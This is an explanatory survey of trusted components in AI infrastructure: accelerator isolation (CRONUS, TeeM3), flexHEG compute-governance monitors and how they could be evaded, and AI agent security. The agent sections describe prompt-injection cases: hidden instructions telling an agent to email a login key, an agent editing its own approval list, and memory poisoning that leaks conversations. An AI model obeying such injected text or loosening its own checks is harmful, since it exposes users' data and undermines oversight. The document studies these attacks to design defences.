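NVIDIA's mode keeps the host out of the GPU but leaves the driver and firmware with broad access. *CRONUS*, a 2022 design for Arm processors by Jiang, Qi and colleagues, divides the trusted software to keep a flaw in one accelerator's driver from exposing the other accelerators. It gives each accelerator its own partition with a small operating system that contains the driver and little else.

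An AI program is split in the same way, with one part running on the main processor and another on the GPU, each in its own protected area. The two parts exchange requests through shared memory that the untrusted operating system cannot read. A program that uses the main processor and a GPU does not have to trust the driver for a different accelerator in the same server.

A component called the secure partition manager sets up the memory that partitions share. If a partition crashes, the manager first removes the other partitions' access to the memory they shared with it. It then has the accelerator and the shared memory cleared before a new operating system starts. If a program tries to use the old shared memory, the processor stops it and reports the failure. If the other partitions kept their access, the program might send secrets to malicious software that had taken the crashed partition's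 place.

Jiang and colleagues ran standard GPU benchmarks with less than 7.1% overhead, and neural network training with less than 0.8%. A crashed partition recovered in hundreds of milliseconds, while restarting the whole machine took about two minutes. The evidence is limited because no commercial processor had the Arm feature they needed. They measured performance on an emulated Arm machine that lacked the feature but was attached to a real NVIDIA GPU, and tested recovery on a second emulator that only imitated a GPU.

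CRONUS also reduces the driver code that a program has to trust, mostly by removing unneeded code. The original operating system code and drivers came to 418,528 lines, and 66,182 were left after the researchers removed what their hardware did not need. A program that does not use the simulated AI accelerator can also exclude its driver, but that driver is only 901 lines. Separating drivers this way would exclude much more code on a server with several large drivers.

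In CRONUS, an attacker who corrupted the secure partition manager could still read every partition's memory, because the manager decides which partition can use each page. The secure monitor beneath it has at least as much power. CRONUS also does not restrict what a GPU's firmware can do within that GPU.

### M3 and TeeM3: a hardware check at each tile

M3 limits what a processor or accelerator can reach by using hardware outside it. It divides a chip into tiles, each containing a processor core, an accelerator or memory. A small hardware unit connects each tile to the rest of the chip and blocks all communication except through configured channels. An accelerator therefore needs no trusted software of its own to enforce these limits. The unit still restricts what a tile can reach even if an attacker controls everything on that tile.

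In the original M3, the kernel configures these units. It runs on its own tile but can give itself or any other tile access to anything, so it is privileged over the whole chip. *TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) changes the hardware to remove this power.

One change lets a program reserve a region of memory for named tiles. The unit at the memory checks every request against that reservation, so it refuses the kernel's requests too. The other change lets a program lock its tile. The kernel can then still propose a new channel, but the unit keeps the channel frozen until the program has inspected and accepted it. The kernel can also still reset a tile to recover it from a misbehaving program. A reset ends the program and invalidates its channels, so the kernel cannot substitute another program to receive the original program's messages.

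Asmussen and colleagues built a prototype on a reprogrammable chip with eight processing tiles and two memory tiles. Setting up a channel took less than 4% longer than in the unprotected version. The check slowed access to main memory by less than 1.5%, and access to very fast memory inside a tile by up to 20%. Encryption and hashing accelerators had less than 5% overhead in tests, and a database showed no measurable slowdown.

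TeeM3 still has a privileged core for confidentiality and integrity, which its designers call the root of trust. It runs on a separate tile, manages the memory reservations, measures each protected program and signs attestation reports. An attacker who corrupted it could change the reservations and sign false reports about them. But TeeM3 reduces the trusted software for confidentiality and integrity from about 248,000 processor instructions in M3 to about 73,000, including the small library that each protected program uses.

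The kernel and the program loader still set up the first channels, before a program locks its tile. They could make mistakes or tamper with this setup, so the attestation report includes the state of the hardware units, and the program's owner has to check that state before sending any secrets. The kernel also remains in the TCB for availability.

| | CRONUS | M3 | TeeM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the boundary | Page tables and Arm's device protection | Hardware unit at each tile | Hardware unit at each tile, with locks and reserved memory |
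| What configures access | Secure partition manager | Kernel | Kernel proposes channels, programs accept them, and the root of trust manages reserved memory |
| What corrupting that component exposes | All partitions | All tiles | Kernel: availability. Root of trust: reserved memory and attestation |

TeeM3 also keeps its permissions in registers on the chip. GPUBreach used Rowhammer to flip bits in page tables stored in GPU memory. Under TeeM3, the same kind of flip could corrupt a program's data but should not be able to expand a channel's permissions. The designers do not claim protection against Rowhammer in general.

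### What an AI cluster would need

Neither design is ready for a large AI service. CRONUS works on a single server, and TeeM3 is meant for industrial robots, medical devices and cars. But checking each accelerator's requests from outside the accelerator would suit a cluster, because GPUs that share a model often need much less of one another's memory than the links between them let them reach.

Suppose the 140 GB model described earlier is split evenly across eight GPUs, so that each holds 17.5 GB of weights. In one common arrangement, the GPUs exchange intermediate results but never need one another's weights. If each token's result has 8,192 numbers of two bytes, a buffer for 4,096 tokens takes 67 MB. A hardware unit at each GPU's links could restrict neighbouring GPUs to that buffer, or to a separate buffer for each neighbour. Corrupted firmware on one GPU could then read that GPU's weights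 and the shared results, but not the other 122.5 GB of weights.

The unit would have to be outside the control of the GPU's firmware, or a corrupted GSP could switch it off. NVIDIA would have to build it into the GPU or the link hardware. A cloud provider could adopt a design like CRONUS without new accelerator hardware, but would need a driver it could modify. Jiang's team used an open-source driver for NVIDIA's GPUs and had to reverse-engineer NVIDIA's software to support their card.

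The checks would also have to be much faster. An H100 can receive about 450 GB a second over NVLink. If this arrives in requests of 128 bytes, the unit would have to check about 3.5 billion requests a second, while most of TeeM3's prototype runs at 100 MHz. Each of the prototype's units can store 16 reserved regions, which is enough for a GPU to give each of seven neighbours a separate buffer, but not enough for NVIDIA's larger systems, where NVLink connects each GPU to 71 others.

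Extending TeeM3 beyond one chip would also require its units to encrypt and authenticate their traffic. Within a chip, the units can rely on the sender's identity because the internal network supplies it and software cannot forge it, but an attacker could forge it on a cable between machines. The units would have to cover network cards that transfer data directly to GPU memory too, since a card could otherwise bypass the limits on NVLink.

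It would be convenient for a central manager to configure all these units across the cluster, but if it could change any channel, it would be a single point of failure for every model running there. TeeM3's rule that changes to a program's channels require that program's approval would limit this power. Asmussen and colleagues suggest adding similar locks and reset counters to the IOMMU, which servers already have. The host could then assign GPUs and replace broken ones, but it could not redirect a running model's data without approval from the model owner's software.

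## Hardware monitors that must read the workload they check

The designs described so far make a component safer by removing access it does not need. This does not work when the component needs wide access to do its job. A device that checks how someone uses an AI accelerator has to see the data and instructions it checks. If it also enforces rules, it needs the power to stop the accelerator.

### The flexHEG proposal

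One proposal for such a device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple developed the original idea, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. Two governments might both want to limit the training of very powerful models, but neither will do so without evidence that the other complies, and neither wants foreign inspectors reading its models. Rival powers are unlikely to agree on an inspector they both trust, so Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that hardware do the checking.

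FlexHEG adds two parts to an accelerator. The guarantee processor is an auditable chip that monitors the accelerator and checks whether its use follows the rules. The secure enclosure surrounds both chips and detects physical tampering. If someone breaks into it, the enclosure erases the secret keys, and it can also disable the accelerator permanently, for example by blowing tiny fuses. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A corrupted guarantee processor could therefore stop an accelerator but not destroy it.

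Suppose two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how guarantee processors could check this across many accelerators:

1. The operator restarts every accelerator to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor starts a log, with its own accelerator's count at zero.
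2. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its accelerator performs.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
4. The receiving guarantee processor merges the two logs, keeping the higher count for each accelerator.
5. The sum of the counts in a log is the most computation that could have contributed to the data.

Let *L*ⱼ(*s*) be the count that guarantee processor *j* holds for accelerator *s*. When *i* sends data to *j*, step 4 is

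*L*ⱼ(*s*) ← max(*L*ᵢ(*s*), *L*ⱼ(*s*))

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. The logs avoid this by listing each accelerator's operations separately, in this case 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million accelerators takes up only about 30 MB.

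At the end, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that the total was below the limit. The other government does not learn the exact count or anything else about the model.

### The interlock

The count is useless if the operator can give the guarantee processor false data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock that places the guarantee processor, or a buffer it can read, on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The operator cannot route work around the interlock, and the interlock's designers do not need to know how the accelerator works internally. The interlock also encrypts data leaving the enclosure and controls which other accelerators can read it by controlling the exchange of keys.

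This design is close to Anderson's reference monitor. Every transfer goes through the interlock, the enclosure protects the interlock from tampering, and the interlock's designers want it to be simple enough to audit. But a reference monitor needs only the identities of the requester and the requested object, while a guarantee processor may have to read the object's contents.

Interlocks are harder to put on faster data paths. An H100 moves about 3 TB a second to and from its own memory, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of that traffic would take the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power. They estimate about 3% for NVLink, which carries 900 GB a second, and about 0.5% for PCIe, the route to the wider network, which carries 128 GB a second.

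### Wide access without backdoors

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full flexHEG system. Among other things, the system must have access to the workload's data, be able to control how the accelerator is used, and have "no surveillance/control backdoors". These requirements do not strictly contradict each other, because a backdoor means secret surveillance or control, and the monitor's official access is public. But the ban on backdoors restricts how people may use that access and leaves the access itself in place. The circuits that read weights to check a rule could also read them for a spy, and the mechanism that blocks a forbidden training run could also block a rival's permitted one.

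The guarantee processor is therefore a privileged core for every workload on its accelerator. Designers cannot let it read less than the rule requires, but they can limit what it sends out. If it can send only 1 KB of certificates a day, a corrupted guarantee processor would need more than 380,000 years to leak the 140 GB model from the earlier example.

The interlock design lacks this protection because all outgoing data passes through the guarantee processor or hardware it controls. A modern network card can carry 100 GB a second, so the same model could leak in 1.4 seconds. Limiting the certificates would not help much, because the guarantee processor also holds the encryption keys. Each key is only 32 bytes long, and an accomplice who had recorded the encrypted traffic would need only the keys to read it.

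Those keys also extend the damage to other accelerators. Each guarantee processor uses one key for everything its accelerator sends and shares that key with every recipient, so that sending the same data to many recipients is efficient. If 1,000 accelerators all exchange data, a single corrupted guarantee processor holds the keys of the other 999. Someone who could tap the network could then read or forge all their traffic.

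Petrie and Aarne mention a simpler interlock that reads the buffer but leaves encryption to other hardware. They suggest it because it would be easier to build, but it would also be safer if that hardware prevented the monitor from accessing the keys. However, the monitor could no longer control which accelerators can read the data.

### Where the monitor could go

The table below compares six positions. It combines Petrie and Aarne's descriptions with what each position would let a corrupted monitor do.

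| Position | Can read | Can alter | Can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor on the AI chip | Chip state and GPU memory | The same | All work on the chip | Outsiders cannot easily audit a proprietary chip |
| Processor in the memory stack | Weights and results stored there | The same | Work that uses that memory | Requires new memory chips |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and GPU memory if allowed | Traffic, and GPU memory if allowed | Work that spans servers | Misses traffic that stays on NVLink |
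| Server management module | Power use and board status, perhaps GPU memory | Host firmware, on many servers | The whole server | Off the data path, so easier to deceive |
| Plug-in PCIe device | GPU memory, if allowed | GPU memory, if allowed to write | Nothing directly | An attacker could falsify what it reads |
| Separate power sensor | Electricity use | Nothing | Nothing | Sees no data |

A monitor on the AI chip would have the best evidence, because an attacker would struggle to tamper with signals that never leave the chip. NVIDIA's GPUs already contain 10 to 40 small processors that could run such a monitor, including the GPU System Processor (GSP). However, rival governments would then have to trust NVIDIA's closed design and signing key.

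Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising choice for developers outside the chip companies. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and a data centre can install cards from another manufacturer, as Amazon does. But in NVIDIA's larger systems, NVLink connects 72 GPUs without using the network cards, so if a model fits within those GPUs, little of its computation is visible to a network monitor.

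To see more, the card would have to read GPU memory directly. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocked other companies' devices from doing this. NVIDIA would have to reopen access it had closed to protect customers, and a flaw in the monitor could then expose the weights the mode is meant to hide.

### Inspecting the design and the chips

The flexHEG studies recommend publishing the guarantee processor's design and software. Engineers could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips. Publication lets rival governments look for backdoors, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two public encryption standards. It recommends that rival states develop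 the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another.

Inspectors would also have to check that the factory built the published design. The proposal is to test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and compare detailed images of some of the chips with the design. If inspectors recognise every compromised device they sample, the chance of catching at least one of *n* is

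1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is 63% if 1,000 devices are compromised and over 99% if 5,000 are, but only 0.1% if one is. Sampling is useful against a state that wants to break a training limit, which would need to compromise many accelerators. It does little to prevent theft of weights, for which one device may be enough. Assigning devices to customers at random helps a little, since the attacker cannot choose who receives the compromised one.

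MIRI's essay on TEEs also calls the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for this kind of monitoring. The problem applies to flexHEG too, although its designers hope a small, dedicated chip will be easier to audit than a whole accelerator.

### Who may update the monitor

The guarantee processor needs updates, because its software will have flaws and the rules will change. Whoever can update it can also make it report everything it reads. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it.

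With this rule, any *k* parties acting together can install a harmful update, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block a necessary one. Suppose five governments hold keys. If all five must sign, four of them cannot add a backdoor without the fifth, but any one of them can block a security fix. If three signatures are enough, three governments can impose an update on the other two, and blocking an update also takes three. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* to make abuse harder also makes it easier to block a necessary update.

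Obstruction is more serious if software expires without updates. Petrie and colleagues explain that a reliable off-switch has to work by withholding permission to continue, because an accelerator's owner could block a command to stop. For example, a guarantee processor might halt the accelerator unless it receives a new update every three months. But a government that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could then stop everyone else's by refusing to sign updates.

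*International Security Applications* suggests letting a majority extend the life of the current version when the parties cannot agree on a new one. But with three parties, two could still threaten to withhold the extension from the third. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly agree to a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres.

Dalrymple's original idea included permanent limits on future rules, so that no update could make the devices report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably infeasible in early versions, because engineers would have to define "backdoor" precisely in a formal language, then write a bottom layer of firmware that enforces the definition and that nobody can ever correct. Even if they succeeded, the governments that control the rules might not agree to bind themselves. Petrie and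 colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the original idea's privacy is probably to drop forced updates and use the devices only for verification.

### Processors that vote

Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same instructions on guarantee processors from different manufacturers. With three processors, the majority output can override a wrong one. *International Security Applications* describes a version for two rival blocs. Each bloc makes one processor, and the device locks if the two outputs differ.

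Suppose each processor has a 2% chance of being corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. Writing *p* for this chance, the probability that at least two of the three are corrupted, and so can form a wrong majority, is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.12%

The chance that at least one is corrupted is

1 − (1 − *p*)³ ≈ 5.9%

| Arrangement | Attacker can get a false result accepted | Attacker can read the workload | Attacker can halt the chip |
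|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two that must agree | 0.04% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Three, majority decides | 0.12% | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| Three that must all agree | 0.0008% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Voting therefore protects the integrity of the result but exposes secrets to more processors, because each one has to read the workload. A majority vote also makes the chip harder to halt, but if all three processors must agree, any one of them can halt it. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that one compromised processor could sabotage the accelerator, but they do not discuss the greater exposure of secrets.

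If the processors' outputs must match before anything leaves the device, a corrupted processor can read the weights but cannot simply transmit them, because the other two would not produce the same message. It would need a side channel, such as small delays in its answers or electrical signals that someone nearby could measure. Such channels are usually slow, but if the processors hold the encryption keys, leaking a single 32-byte key may be enough.

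Open design also conflicts with diversity. If three manufacturers build the same published design, they share its flaws, and the calculation no longer holds. Three separate designs would be more independent, but there would be three times as much to audit.

The circuit that compares the outputs is another single point of failure, and both blocs would have to trust the enclosure that protects it. One suggestion is to nest two enclosures, each made by a different bloc. That would make maintenance harder, which is already a problem for sealed accelerators. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 GPUs, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware.

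### Monitors with less access

A monitor could have less access if its users accepted weaker guarantees. The simplest restriction is to let it read workloads but not stop them. If it were corrupted, it could leak data but not shut down a data centre. Even a working monitor could not prevent a violation, so governments would have to punish violators by other means, such as refusing to sell them more chips. *International Security Applications* argues that an agreement enforced this way would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips themselves. If one side broke it, the other could respond at once, whereas chips that enforced the rules would keep restraining the side that had not found a way around them.

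The monitor could also check random samples. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU. It could repeat roughly one operation in 192 and compare the results. The monitor would have a 99.5% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1,000 operations, but only a 0.5% chance of catching one who falsified a single operation.

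Sampling limits the monitor's access only if some other circuit selects the samples, because a monitor that can select any address can read everything. Even random samples gradually reveal data that does not change. For example, 1,000 random samples, each covering 1/192 of a model's weights, would together include about 99.5% of them. To prevent this, the other circuit would have to keep sampling the same small part of the weights, which would leave the rest unchecked.

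Alternatively, the monitor could receive only summaries, such as the number of operations recorded by the accelerator's own counters. It would never see weights or prompts, but it would depend on the accelerator to count correctly. The summaries would not show what data the developer used, whether the training involved reinforcement learning, or whether the developer ran a required safety test.

Developers could also evade checks that rely on summaries. A developer could stop a training run at the limit and bring the result back as "training data" for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest having auditors check incoming data, or delaying large amounts of it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting to reach 10²⁷. A developer could also build a system from several models, each below the limit. Petrie and colleagues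 expect this to make the system less capable than one large model, so a lower limit might compensate for this workaround.

Power measurements reveal the least about a workload. They may show roughly what kind of work a chip is doing, but alone they cannot establish which model ran, what data it used or what it produced. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but they do not report how accurately it identifies workloads. The measurements are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but a developer who knows how the classifier interprets them could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it looks like a permitted one.

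Some checks can run on existing hardware. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses TEEs to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. According to Petrie and colleagues, engineers have also prototyped model evaluations in which the developer does not see the test, the evaluator does not see the model, and both learn only the result. MIRI's essay argues that such methods could spread without new laws, because companies already use TEEs to sell private AI services. But these methods have the same weaknesses as TEEs, and they cannot stop a developer from running different software without the checks.

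A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an answer, without giving any monitor access to the model. MIRI's essay says the method slows inference by several orders of magnitude, which rules it out for routine use.

Methods that work on existing hardware also matter because new chips take years to come into wide use. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that if a manufacturer built it into its accelerators, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, its new chips would do so between about the start of 2029 and early 2033.

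A monitor could not enforce some rules even with full access to the workload. A model that searches a program for security flaws performs the same computation whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the chip cannot detect the difference, so a rule about the user's purpose does not justify letting a monitor read the workload.

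## Limiting privileged components in AI agent software

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line, in a loop until it finishes a task. The software around the model runs the tools that the model chooses and returns the results. This software has access to the user's request, whereas a chip has no information about why someone wants a program searched for flaws. The software also often holds every password the agent might need, which makes it a privileged core even though the operating system treats it as an ordinary program.

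### Privileged cores above the operating system

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the tools correspond to system calls. The agent's runtime, or orchestration layer, corresponds to the kernel because it decides which tool calls go ahead. But an agent's runtime often has no barrier like a kernel's page tables between itself and the tools it runs.

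Two other components can have similarly wide reach. A credential gateway holds the keys to outside services and uses them for the agent. A long-term memory store keeps facts from past tasks and supplies them to later ones. Someone who can read the store learns about many past tasks, and someone who can write to it can influence future ones.

The kernel offers little protection against a misled agent. If a piece of text misleads the model into emailing a private file to a stranger, the kernel allows it, because the agent's owner may open the file and use the mail server. The runtime is then a confused deputy, using its owner's access on behalf of whoever wrote the text. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes a single model that can run any function in any context as a single point of failure.

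OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, shows how exposed agent software can be. It connects to its user's files, mail and calendar, and it can install extensions written by strangers. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 publicly reported vulnerabilities in its first months, including five critical and 41 high-severity ones. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious extensions.

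### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that routes requests to many model providers, according to VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. A company can run it as a gateway that holds the company's key for each provider. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages.

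According to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice, the maintainers believed that the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner in their automated build process. PyPI's *Incident report litellm telnyx supply chain attack* (2026) also traces it to Trivy, through which an access token had leaked. A scanner has to read code, but it does not need a token for publishing releases. The build process therefore violated least privilege before any customer installed anything.

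One version of litellm had the malicious code in the gateway server itself. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the other version was enough to trigger the code. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, the code stole cloud credentials, the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system that manages containers.

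A gateway that routes prompts does not normally need login keys for other machines. The malware could take them because it ran with all the rights of the account that installed it. If an operator had put the gateway in its own container with only the providers' keys, the attackers could still have stolen those keys and run up bills or read whatever the keys gave access to. However, they would have had to break out of the container to get the rest.

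The maintainers said that customers who used the official Docker container image were not affected, because the image fixes the version of each dependency. PyPI quarantined the package within hours. Trend Micro attributes the quick discovery to a bug that made the malware keep starting copies of itself until machines crashed. The maintainers paused new releases and later adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces a long-lived publishing token with short-lived credentials for an approved build process.

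### Why the model is outside the TCB

An attacker can often misuse an agent without malicious code. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document, web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) explains that this is hard to prevent by training because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's document as one stream of tokens. Markers that show who wrote what are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them.

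Bhattarai and Vu conclude that any separation a model learns from content alone can be forged with nonzero probability. They only sketch a proof, and the probability could be tiny. But even a tiny probability rules out a guarantee, and an attacker can usually try many documents.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as untrusted. It makes no assumption about whether the model is honest, confused or under an attacker's influence. Its TCB contains:

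- the host operating system and the sandboxes that isolate the agent's tools
- the security policy, which states which actions and flows of information are allowed
- the reference monitor, which checks each action against the policy
- the labels that track sensitive data, if the design uses them, and the code that updates them

Tools stay outside the trusted computing base unless the system needs them to enforce the policy. The model can propose any action, but the monitor blocks forbidden ones before they happen.

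Placing the model outside the TCB works only for properties that the monitor can enforce. If the policy forbids sending files to strangers and the monitor checks every way of sending one, a corrupted model cannot break that rule. But the model is still in the TCB for the accuracy of its summaries, because no monitor checks them.

The paper tests its principles against eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial agents. Its summary table lists a failure of least privilege in six of them and tampering with the TCB in two. The case descriptions add one attack to each group, bringing the totals to seven and three. All eleven attacks let information flow where it should not have.

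A small excess of privilege can make an AI agent insecure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but it exempted a network-testing command that could send secrets to an attacker. Another agent, Devin, had a tool for making a test server public, but the tool could expose any server on the agent's machine, including one that gave access to all the machine's files.

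In both cases of tampering, untrusted text could change settings or memory that the agent's later decisions relied on. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit the settings file that listed which commands needed no approval, so a prompt injection could make it approve an attacker's commands. In an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, a malicious page planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

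The eleven cases do not show how common each failure is. Ten come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site is listed among the paper's author affiliations. The paper's conclusions about which defences would have stopped each attack are based on reasoning, without rebuilding the agents to test them.

### Sending one file by email

Suppose Maya asks an agent to email the March budget to Dana, a colleague. The steps below combine Bhattarai and Vu's design, called Trinity, with the tool checks that Sharma and Shah (2026) propose in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*.

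1. Maya chooses the file and Dana's address in a window that the model cannot control. A trusted program creates permissions for this task only: read that file, and send one message to that address within ten minutes.
2. The labelling code marks the budget as internal. Dana's mailbox is also marked internal, so it may receive internal data but not confidential data.
3. The model proposes an action, SendEmail, with a recipient, a subject, a body and an attachment. It has no direct connection to the mail service.
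4. A parser rejects the proposal unless SendEmail is on a fixed list of actions and each argument has the right form.
5. The policy engine, which is ordinary code with no language model in it, compares the proposal with the task's permissions and the labels.
6. If the engine approves, a small program called an adapter sends the message. It runs in its own sandbox and receives the file and a short-lived mail credential, which the model never sees.
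7. The engine records the proposal, its decision and the reason in an append-only log.

Let *T* be the set of actions that the task permits, and let ℓ give the label of a piece of data or a destination. The engine allows action *a*, which sends data *d* to destination *r*, only if

*a* ∈ *T* and ℓ(*d*) ≤ ℓ(*r*)

The body of the message also needs a label. Nobody can yet trace which of a model's inputs influenced a given sentence, so the safe choice is to give the body the highest label of anything the model has read:

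ℓ(body) = max(ℓ(input₁), …, ℓ(inputₙ))

Now suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in the budget for the agent to send Maya's private login key to an outside address. The model may follow it and propose the message, but the engine rejects the message because neither the key nor the address is in *T*. Even if Maya had permitted the address by mistake, the key's confidential label would block the transfer.

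The hidden text could instead tell the model to give Dana a false bank account number in the message. The recipient, file and labels would all be correct, so the engine would approve it. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit because their design is meant to stop actions that the user did not authorise, and permission to send email includes the ability to send harmful email.

Trusted code can reduce this risk by filling in details itself. NCC Group recommends that when a model changes an account, the application look up whose account it is and supply the user's existing session credential. The model then cannot name someone else's account, and the action cannot exceed the user's rights.

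### CaMeL, AgentBound and Trinity

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, runs a model's plan through an interpreter that enforces a policy. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as dates or addresses from untrusted documents. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. A malicious document therefore cannot add a step to the plan, though it can supply a false value.

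On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle untrusted data, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. Some tasks are difficult for CaMeL because the next step depends on the contents of a document that the agent has to read first. For example, if the task is "do what this email asks", whoever wrote the email determines most of the plan.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts an agent's tools instead of its plan. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server provides each set of tools and often runs on the user's machine with all the agent's rights. AgentBound puts each server in a container that starts with no privileges. A manifest file lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using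 the network. The user then approves specific folders and internet addresses.

Bühler and colleagues used language models to draft manifests for 296 popular servers, then asked the maintainers of 96 servers to check the drafts. Seventy-one did not reply, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's 80.9% accuracy figure appears to be the 17 acceptances out of 21 verdicts, so it depends on a small group that chose to answer.

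Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 permissions (96%). Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a permission the server needed and six granted one it did not need. Most errors were therefore of the safer kind, since a missing permission may break a tool, while an unneeded one weakens the protection.

The team then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their account of each case, AgentBound blocked eight attacks, failed to block five, and partly blocked one that combined several methods. It blocked servers that tried to contact an unapproved address. It did not block a server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments went through a different tool that had permission to make them. The containers delayed server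 startup by at most about 0.4 seconds and each later operation by less than a millisecond.

Trinity restricts actions, labels data, and separates a planner from a worker. The planner reads untrusted documents but cannot use privileged tools. The worker can use these tools, but it receives only processed extracts and must go through a policy engine. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no model output can cause a forbidden action if the engine is correct and checks every action. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the harder question is whether an implementation can meet them.

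They have not reported an implementation that does. Their numbers are targets: no forbidden actions in tests, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, less than a 10% drop in completed tasks, and a typical delay under 50 milliseconds per decision. CaMeL's drop in completed tasks from 84% to 77% is about 8% in relative terms, so that target seems realistic.

| Design | What it restricts | What stays trusted | Evaluation |
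|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The plan, and where each value may go | The interpreter, the policies, the labels on data, and the user's request | 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 84% without defences |
| AgentBound | Files, network addresses and secrets for each MCP server | Docker, Linux's isolation features, and the PyPI and Node.js runtimes | Eight of 14 attacks blocked, and one in part |
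| Trinity | Actions, flows of data, and what the planner can use | The parser, policy engine, labelling code, tool adapters and log | Targets only |

AgentBound's TCB, as described, is the largest of the three because it includes the Linux kernel. But CaMeL's interpreter and Trinity's engine also run on an operating system, so a flaw that gave an attacker control of the host's kernel would defeat all three. AgentBound lists this dependence more fully than the other two.

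The LiteLLM compromise suggests another weakness in AgentBound. Its container downloads and installs the server's package before turning on the network restrictions, so malware that runs during installation could send out any secrets the container already holds. AgentBound could avoid this by installing the package in a separate container with no secrets and then copying it into the restricted one.

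Trinity's labels also have a gap. They run from untrusted through internal to confidential, and data may move up this order but not down, which keeps secrets from leaking. Because the rule for writing to memory uses the same order, text from an untrusted page may enter a user's confidential memory. The attack on ChatGPT's memory began the same way. To block such attacks, a design needs a separate label for how trustworthy a source is, and a rule that text from a less trustworthy source cannot enter a more trusted store without approval.

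### Turning a request into permissions

Maya's request was easy to turn into permissions because she chose one file and one recipient. If she had asked the agent to "share the results with the team", someone or something would have had to decide which results she meant, who was on the team, and whether sharing included permission to edit.

Phone apps avoid most of this problem because a developer builds each app for a fixed purpose and chooses its permissions from a standard list. An agent has no fixed purpose, and it may discover halfway through a task that it needs another file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the ideal as a formal policy that allows and denies exactly what the user's request does. Nobody can directly check whether a policy meets this ideal, because the request is ambiguous. Existing systems that translate requests into policies usually use a language model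 and do not verify the result.

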